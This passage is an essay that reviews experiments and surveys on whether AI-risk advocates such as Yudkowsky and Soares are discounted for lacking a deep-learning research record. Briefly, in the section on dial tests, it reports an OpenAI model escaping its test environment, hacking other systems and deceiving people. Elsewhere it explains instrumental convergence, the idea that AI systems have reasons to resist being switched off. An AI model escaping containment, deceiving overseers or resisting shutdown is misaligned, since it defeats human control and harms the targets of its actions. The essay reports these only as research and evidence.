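Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall gap of 16.4 points. But the effect varied a good deal by topic, and on cinemas the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, perhaps because students thought she knew something about films. (With about 30 readers for each source, that result could easily be luck.)

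The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering about 82% and 84% of factual questions correctly. But distrust affected their opinion of the reasoning. Among students who had not already agreed with an article, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 37% when it was distrusted. A reader who calls the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* weak without mentioning its authors' careers may therefore still be reacting to who wrote it.

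*Source credibility* is an audience's judgement of a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, and Hovland and Weiss varied the two together. American students in 1951 presumably distrusted *Pravda* because they expected it to lie, whereas the usual complaint against Yudkowsky is that he doesn't know enough about neural networks. Findings about speakers suspected of lying may not apply to speakers suspected of lacking expertise.

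The experiment also had no group that read the articles unsigned. Hovland and Weiss attributed the gap mainly to rejection of the distrusted sources, but acknowledged that only a neutral baseline could show whether the distrusted names had lowered agreement or the trusted ones had raised it. The same doubt applies to AI risk advocates. If a legislator gives Hinton's warning more weight than Yudkowsky's, that difference alone doesn't show whether she discounts Yudkowsky's or treats it as she would an anonymous warning and gives Hinton's extra weight.

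### Whether the effect lasts

Four weeks later the gap had gone. Net opinion change toward the trusted sources' positions had fallen by 10.7 points, to 12.3%, while net change toward the distrusted sources' positions had risen by 7.4 points, to 14.0%. Psychologists call this kind of delayed rise a *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss proposed that students remembered the content but gradually stopped connecting it with its source. Students could do this without forgetting the source altogether. Of those who had not at first agreed with a distrusted source, 55% could still name it after four weeks.

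The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the initial gap. Only 61 students were present on all three occasions. Each had two distrusted sources, which gave 122 cases, so a rise of 7.4 points is a net shift of nine cases. The significance test compared the two changes with each other and did not show that the rise alone was more than chance.

Even if sleeper effects are real, Yudkowsky may not benefit from one. Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources that could have argued either side. They warned that the effect might not appear when a speaker is so closely associated with a position that anyone who thinks about the issue also thinks of the speaker. Many machine-learning researchers associate Yudkowsky with AI extinction in this way. A legislator's assistant who has never heard of him is more likely to remember the argument and forget who made it.

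### Audiences that care and audiences that know

Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of this research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004). A highly credible source generally persuades people more than a less credible one, but under some conditions the less credible source persuades them more. Pornpitakpan sorts the variables that change the effect of credibility into five categories (source, message, channel, receiver and destination). Researchers have studied message and receiver variables most.

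According to the elaboration-likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who care about a subject and can follow an argument about it mostly judge the argument. People who lack the interest, time or knowledge rely more on shortcuts, such as the author's credentials.

On this theory, an advocate's record should influence a busy legislator more than it influences a machine-learning researcher who reads the advocate's whole book. But the researcher probably already has firm opinions on the subject, and may use the advocate's lack of a record as a reason to stop reading. The theory also implies that the people who rely most on an advocate's record are the least able to tell whether it is relevant.

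### A swapped source for claims about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source of claims about AI's effect on energy use, not about extinction. Their final sample was 2,142 Americans recruited online. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. The claims came from a scientific source for about half the readers of each text and from a news article for the other half. A control group read neither text.

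The text's content had a large effect. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and by 30.4 when it cited the news. On a similar scale, the positive text also raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points, but this result was borderline statistically significant.

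The source made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues compared scientists with the news on 14 outcomes for each of two messages, and the source mattered in only one of those 28 comparisons. The positive text increased preference for AI-enabled fridges by 9 points more when it cited scientists than when it cited the news. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 28 comparisons would look significant by chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Hafner, Elmes and Read on households' heating choices, in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference either.

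This is surprising at first, because participants had said beforehand that they trusted scientists far more than the news media, at about 74 points out of 100 against 47. But the change of source was small. Someone who reads in a news article that AI could consume 29.2 terawatt-hours a year will probably assume that a researcher worked out the figure, so both groups may have been trusting scientists. The claims were also about quantities that somebody could measure or model. Readers have to rely much more on the author's judgement to accept a prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone, so the author's identity could matter more. The experiment is decent evidence that the public often ignores the source label on a factual claim about AI, but weak evidence about how people respond to extinction warnings.

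### Whether an AI research record impresses the public

A deep-learning record can only add to an advocate's credibility with people who know about it. Americans generally think well of science but know little about scientists, and according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, they usually cannot name a living one. Most of the public therefore knows only as much of Hinton's record as a presenter mentions when introducing him, and "Nobel Prize winner" probably adds more to his credibility than a description of Boltzmann machines would.

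It might also matter that the record is in AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest overall. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

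| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The public rates AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by about a quarter of a point on competence and more than twice that on trustworthiness. A record of AI research mainly shows competence, which the public already grants AI scientists to a fair degree, and it also places the speaker in a group whose motives people doubt. Yudkowsky might therefore lose little with a general audience by lacking such a record, and might even gain from being an outsider.

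That last step is speculative, because the surveys asked about AI scientists as a group, and respondents may have pictured people who build and promote the technology. An AI scientist who warns against AI might also be more believable, like the company researcher in the earlier example. The lowest score in the table is for unintended consequences, so an AI scientist who says the field has created something dangerous is agreeing with what many people already think.

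Politics is less of a complication for AI scientists than for climate scientists. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on AI scientists and 0.85 on scientists in general in 2025, and by 1.32 on climate scientists in 2023.

### Tests of what to say

Campaigners have tested warnings about AI on the public, but mostly to find out what to say rather than who should say it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public over AI risks. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four statements each time. The statements came from a set of 18, three on each of six themes.

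Statements about jobs did best, followed by statements about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method forces people to choose, a low score means that they found other themes more compelling. Someone who found all 18 statements alarming would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. Participants also had to say what would make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and people can believe a warning without wanting to sign anything.

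The test did not vary the messenger's name, so it does not show whether the messenger matters. Its closest evidence is that, on jobs and children, statements that described a risk did better than statements that appealed to consensus or to what other people think. This hints that citing authorities is not especially persuasive, but appealing to consensus is not the same as citing a named expert.

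The poor score for existential risk suggests another reason people might respond poorly to Yudkowsky and Soares. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers people's defences against thinking about death, although they concede they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. If they are right, people would also respond poorly to the same words from Hinton, and an observer could mistake dislike of the message for doubts about the speaker's credibility.

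Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July, participants were told to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect".

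This result doesn't establish that evidence persuades people and experts don't, because the second script also openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The groups were small, and the published summary gives no scores. The test also compared three famous executives with an event, so it can't show how a researcher would have compared with an advocate. The result does fit the dissenting MIRI employee's view, described earlier, that warnings need empirical grounding. Yudkowsky could have told the Hugging Face story as well as Hinton could, since neither would have needed to do the research himself.

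Participants in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to be believed about extinction to win support for modest regulation, though they almost certainly do if they want a halt.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have shown the public or AI researchers the same extinction warning under different authors' names. Two studies of researchers, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and a set of ratings collected by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, varied what participants read rather than the author's name.

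The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book. Soares, one of the advocates, spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimates and six lowered them.

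Soares persuaded some of the audience despite having no deep-learning record. But nobody else gave the same talk to a comparable audience, so we can't tell whether Hinton would have moved them by 6 points or by 15. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already worried, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares is also a co-author of the study.

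Responses varied with people's familiarity with the subject. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimates and two lowered them. The question was about exposure to arguments that AI is an existential risk, so these "experts" need not have been machine-learning researchers, and their responses are not good evidence that people who know the field discount Soares's case. They had also probably heard his case before, which could by itself explain why most of them didn't change their estimates. Kestin and Soares themselves call the evidence of a downward trend weak, because only two of the experts changed their minds.

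A better study would use a single warning of perhaps 600 words and vary the author's record and recency independently. Four descriptions would do it, all of people at universities who have spent twenty years thinking about AI:

| | Does technical work now | Does no technical work now |
|---|---|---|
| Has a deep-learning record | Known for neural-network experiments, and still runs them | Known for neural-network experiments, but stopped in 2022 to warn the public |
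| Has no deep-learning record | Known for essays on AI, and has recently begun training networks | Known for essays on AI, and now warns the public full time |

A fifth group would read the warning unsigned, to provide the baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Signers would be described but not named, so that readers couldn't react to Yudkowsky's or Hinton's fame. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could find four real people who fit the descriptions, have all four sign the text, and tell each reader in the other four groups about only one of them.

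Readers would then estimate the chance of extinction, say whether they support a halt, and judge how well argued the text is. The study would be more useful with two warnings, one that superintelligence would be dangerous and one that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The second claim depends more on how deep learning works, so readers with good reasons to discount the essayist's view should discount that claim more. If they discounted both equally, they would probably be reacting to the essayist's status.

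Brodeur and colleagues calculated that two groups need 394 people each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If readers' estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that difference would be 6 points. Five groups would require 1,970 people for each version of the warning, or about 2,320 if 15% of responses are unusable. Testing whether recency matters more for authors with a record than for those without one would take about twice as many readers per group, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two.

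An online panel could supply that many members of the public. AI researchers are harder to recruit, but 2,778 answered a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, and that many would fill five groups of about 555. Policymakers would be the hardest to recruit in sufficient numbers. With 100 legislative staff in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a modest discount.

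These participants would all have to read the text, as Hovland and Weiss's students did, but a legislator's assistant can throw a report away after seeing who wrote it. The study should therefore show some participants only a headline and a description of the author, and record how many choose to read on. An author's record could have its largest effect on that choice, and an experiment that required everyone to read would miss it.

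## What studies of machine-learning researchers show

Machine-learning researchers are the audience most likely to notice that an advocate has no deep-learning record. Nobody has yet tested how they respond to the same warning under different authors' names, so the evidence about them comes from studies done for other reasons. In three of these, all from 2022, researchers rated or discussed arguments about AI risk, and the later studies are surveys. Some of the attitudes recorded in 2022 have probably changed since ChatGPT made the subject familiar.

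### Eight texts and 28 readers

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) randomly selected researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table gives the combined ranking.

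| Rank | Author | Text or talk | Author's background in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More is Different for AI" | Machine-learning professor |
| 2 | Vael Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Not an AI researcher |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Professor working on language models |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Co-founder of OpenAI and researcher there |
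| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor and co-author of a leading textbook |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" | Alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Analyst at a grant-making foundation |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Philosopher at the same foundation |

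Gates and Bowman ranked about the same, as did Schulman and Russell, and small gaps in the ranking mean little. On the liking scale, where 4 is neutral, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. One reader of the Gates and Burns study calculated that, if Steinhardt and Gates were equally popular, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers. They wanted realism and empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. A foundation analyst and a philosopher ranked lowest. An advocate like Yudkowsky, who writes philosophical essays about extinction and has run no experiments, would seem to be at a disadvantage on all these points.

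Author, style and content varied together. Carlsmith writes as a philosopher and argues that AI systems may seek power and cause a catastrophe, while Steinhardt writes as a professor who trains networks and argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. A researcher who prefers Steinhardt may be responding to his job, his examples or his milder conclusion. Everyone also went through the material in the same order, beginning with Russell and Bowman, and researchers might have reacted differently to Carlsmith's argument if they had met it at a different point.

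Readers of the results disagreed about which of these differences mattered. One suspected that status did, and that people call a claim deep when someone they respect makes it but "speculative" or "philosophical" when a stranger does. In that reader's view, the written comments would be consistent with researchers reacting to names. The reader proposed testing this by keeping the texts and swapping the authors. Gates agreed that status or perceived expertise seemed important, but doubted there would be the money or the access to researchers to test it.

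Another reader suspected that researchers preferred Steinhardt's posts because of their content. The posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred safety texts that leave out the alarming part. Gates and Burns asked people whether they liked a text and agreed with it, but not whether it had changed their minds. A researcher could give Steinhardt's posts the highest rating without changing how they work.

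Gates's own talk doesn't fit either explanation well. It was about alignment and existential risk throughout, and Gates was not an AI researcher, yet it did at least as well as material by an OpenAI co-founder and by the author of the textbook many participants had studied. Christiano is also an exception, since he had a strong technical record but came sixth.

The talk may have succeeded because it described what about 100 machine-learning researchers had told Gates in interviews, so the audience was hearing AI researchers' views at second hand. Gates had also spent many hours talking to practitioners, which is how people acquire what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and could address researchers' real objections. Another possible explanation is that the participants were being polite, because Gates's name appeared throughout the survey and they had not yet been paid. Gates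 thought this made little difference, as they seemed happy to criticise.

### Conversations with researchers

The talk drew on interviews Gates held with 97 people in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 were chosen from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented them with two arguments that are central to MIRI's case. One is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people shutting them down.

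The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who disagreed said, among other things, that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that designers wouldn't choose goals that caused the problem. None of these objections to the arguments depends on what the speaker has published. Many of the researchers had also had little contact with the field of AI safety. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

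When Gates contacted them again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So a person with no deep-learning record can apparently get machine-learning researchers to take these arguments seriously. But "a lasting effect" is vague, the researchers were reporting to their own interviewer, and nobody with a stronger record did comparable interviews. Gates was also asking questions, which people receive more warmly than a warning that everyone will die.

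Gates and a colleague who analysed the interviews suggested that researchers who doubt that human-level AI will ever exist might respond best to a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background. They based this advice on a lot of experience but did not test it.

Marius Hobbhahn had the technical standing that Gates lacked, as he was doing a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, ranging from brief chats beside a poster to long discussions. He found people more open than he had expected, but tone mattered a great deal. They were less likely to take him seriously when he began with extinction, and more likely to be interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what is happening inside a network.

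Hobbhahn has some sympathy with this reaction. He is sceptical when someone tells him that nuclear power plants will end civilisation, because he can't think of a mechanism. He supposes that people who have never heard how AI could cause extinction conclude that the speaker wants attention or does no serious research.

Hobbhahn's account is useful because the same person tried different messages. If his impression is right, warning about extinction reduces a speaker's credibility even when he works in machine learning, so anyone who said what Yudkowsky says would meet some of the same hostility. But Hobbhahn didn't choose his openings at random or record how each person responded, and he was getting better at explaining the subject over time.

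He also noticed several effects of authority:

- Doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but take a paper seriously, even one that no journal had reviewed.
- Senior people were quicker to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn thought that they might be protecting their status, that they had far more experience than he did, or that they had seen too many waves of hype collapse. He had spoken to only a handful of professors.
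- The conversations became easier over the years. He thought people might trust him more now that he was a doctoral student, and he could point to established academics who shared the concern. Better arguments and more capable AI may have helped too.

The preference for papers may hurt MIRI more than its spokesmen's lack of experiments. Yudkowsky has written mostly online essays, and MIRI kept much of its later research secret, so a doctoral student might dismiss his case because of its format before learning anything about his career. This would be fairly easy to fix, since a good theoretical paper requires no experiments.

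### Researchers who had not met the argument

A researcher who rejects an advocate's warning may never have come across the reasoning behind it. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well people who work in AI knew that reasoning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

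The central idea in the survey is *instrumental convergence*, which holds that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess both do better if nobody switches them off, so both have a reason to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would take the resources people need depends on this kind of reasoning. Yet 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

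| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to want what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data) | 43% |
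| Markov random fields (a kind of statistical model) | 41% |

The least familiar concept, coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's own. But the last two rows are a reason not to read too much into the others. Empirical risk minimisation is a standard description of what most training does, so many of the 43% of researchers who barely knew the term must have been doing it for years. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some researchers accepted the idea without knowing its name.

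Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was weak (R = −0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, several of whom Field recruited through a fellowship he had taken part in. They knew the terms and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

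Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. A researcher may even have skipped the reading because the best-known author on the subject has no deep-learning record, in which case doubts about that author's credibility would have caused the unfamiliarity.

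Field then gave each participant one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by a former OpenAI employee
- a *WIRED* article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

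Participants found Russell's arguments the most convincing. Concern about AI risk rose slightly after the readings, but no shift was statistically significant.

Field's survey assigned readings at random, but they differed in argument and tone as well as author, so it can't isolate the author's effect. Russell's essay may have received the top rating because of his reputation or because it was better. The same essay came fifth out of eight in Gates and Burns's ranking, so weaker competition may partly explain its success in Field's survey.

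The absence of a significant shift doesn't rule out a discount either. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly a whole point on Field's five-point scale. That is the distance from "neutral" to "agree", and one short excerpt rarely moves a reader that far. If an author's record changed researchers' opinions by half a point, Field would probably have missed it.

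### One worry or a probability

Far more researchers have answered surveys about AI risk itself. The results seem to conflict, and each side of the debate cites the ones that support its view.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a University College London survey from June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 replies. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

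In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, contrasted this result with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and wrote that most researchers "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios". The article introduces the book's author as "one prominent artificial intelligence researcher", so it gave readers no reason to discount him for lacking a research record.

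AI Impacts, a research organisation with some funding from backers of effective altruism, has been asking researchers for probabilities since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

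AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of 19,874 people replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median probability had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

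The UCL and AI Impacts findings are compatible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy or disempower humanity, and is nearly certain that it will spread lies during the next election. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well write "misinformation". She would then be among the 97% in the UCL study who didn't name existential risk, and also in the more worried half of the field in the AI Impacts survey.

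The UCL categories also separate people with related fears, which is why Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Besides the 3.4% of respondents who named existential risk, 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% named advanced AI and 1.0% named disempowerment. Some answers may be counted in more than one category, so these groups together make up at most about 10% of respondents.

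Other surveys show that results depend on the question asked. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 international experts, not all of them machine-learning researchers, rated 24 risks over several rounds.

| When asked | What researchers or experts had to judge | Result |
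|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| 2023 | The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5% |
| Mid-2024 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| December 2024 | The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 10% |
| Published 2025 (Field) | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
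| Late 2025 | The chance that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe within five years, for instance over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

An event that costs $100 billion is much less severe than extinction, and people can agree that researchers should be concerned without committing to a number. Even small changes in wording can affect the answers. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

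Question wording explains only part of the difference between the UCL and AI Impacts results. In the UCL survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. Someone who literally believed there was a 10% chance of extinction would probably not say that the benefits balance the risks, so some AI Impacts respondents may not have meant their numbers very seriously. The samples also differed, since UCL's included people who use AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI, while AI Impacts contacted only researchers who had published at six leading venues.

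Both surveys probably under-represent people at frontier companies. Three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples. People who stopped publishing to campaign would also be missing from the 2024 survey, which is the selection effect described earlier.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the important comparison is between these probabilities and their own. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will reject the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whether Yudkowsky or Hinton makes it. But she might easily accept a milder warning, and perhaps some of the proposed policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping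 frontier development, though slowing is much less than the halt the book proposes.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5.4% of respondents worried most about the public's misunderstanding of AI and 5.1% about hype, compared with 3.4% for existential risk. Some of these researchers may think that people who fear AI don't know what they are talking about. One complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But that complaint is about the general public, so it is weak evidence of how researchers regard MIRI.

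### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

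Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She said at least one survey should ask about it, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

The main extinction question is about "future AI advances" and includes no assumption about how capable the machines will become, so Dietterich's first point doesn't apply to it. His second point is stronger, and Grace largely accepts it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable. In 2023, for example, the median answer was 5% among researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, but 10% among other researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more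 probable.

Grace also admits that respondents may have been thinking more of disempowerment than of literal extinction. She argues that even rough guesses refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Such guesses are enough for a study of researchers' attitudes, but they give a legislator little help in deciding how large the risk is.

Dietterich's refusal raises another problem, since sceptics may decline to take a survey that annoys them. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

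This last argument covers worried people who were keen to take part, but not sceptics who stayed away. A rough calculation suggests that a great many sceptics would have to have stayed away to change the overall picture much. About 17,000 of the 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 didn't respond. Suppose that one in ten of these stayed away out of scepticism and would have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled those who replied. The share of all invited researchers giving 5% or more would then fall from about half to about 46%, and the median would slip below 5%.

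The UCL survey is more vulnerable to this kind of error. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from about 4% of the people they had emailed. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

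In 2022 Grace also sent out survey invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and MIRI, and some with no logo. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of recipients responded to each combination of logos. She changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't call it a careful experiment. Answering a survey also takes much less trust than believing a warning. Still, if machine-learning researchers had widely regarded MIRI as disreputable in 2022, its logo should have put some of them off, and Grace saw no sign that it did.

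## How the 2025 book was received

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had to explain their verdicts, which survey respondents seldom do. The reviewers' reasons help show whether readers who reject the warning are reacting to Yudkowsky and Soares's careers or to something in the book.

The book sold well. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and it appeared on the *New York Times* best-seller lists of 5 October for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that it reached eighth in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in the British one. Early readers gave it 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Early buyers of a book with this title are probably already worried about AI, so the ratings don't mean much. But the authors' thin research record clearly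 didn't keep them from reaching a large audience.

### How readers heard about the authors

Many of those readers would not have known that the record was thin. Penguin, the book's British publisher, introduces Yudkowsky and Soares on its page for the book as "two pioneering researchers in the field". Grace Byron, reviewing the book for *The Washington Post*, thought it read like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored", but she treated them as experts on their subject. The University College London article about the survey of AI researchers, described earlier, called Yudkowsky a prominent AI researcher. Kelsey Piper came closest to mentioning a gap. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, her review for The Argument, she described Yudkowsky as "once an artificial intelligence researcher". She didn't hold this against him, and wrote that the only question that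 matters is whether the book's claim is correct.

Other reviewers judged Yudkowsky's standing by his influence. *The end is nigh* (2025), a hostile review in The Spectator Australia, said he deserves more attention than most people who scream that the sky is falling, because he was among the first to take superintelligence seriously and helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the *New Statesman*, also began with Yudkowsky's influence on powerful people, but made a joke of it, noting that he had gained it "through blogging and fanfiction". Such influence isn't good evidence of expertise, since a person can inspire others to found AI companies without understanding how to train a network.

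An author's standing can also raise readers' expectations, which may make them harder to please. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the effective-altruism forum, describes one reader's disappointment with the book. The reviewer had looked forward to it because Yudkowsky had worked on AI safety for over twenty years, and he had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why advanced versions could be dangerous.

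### Thirteen responses

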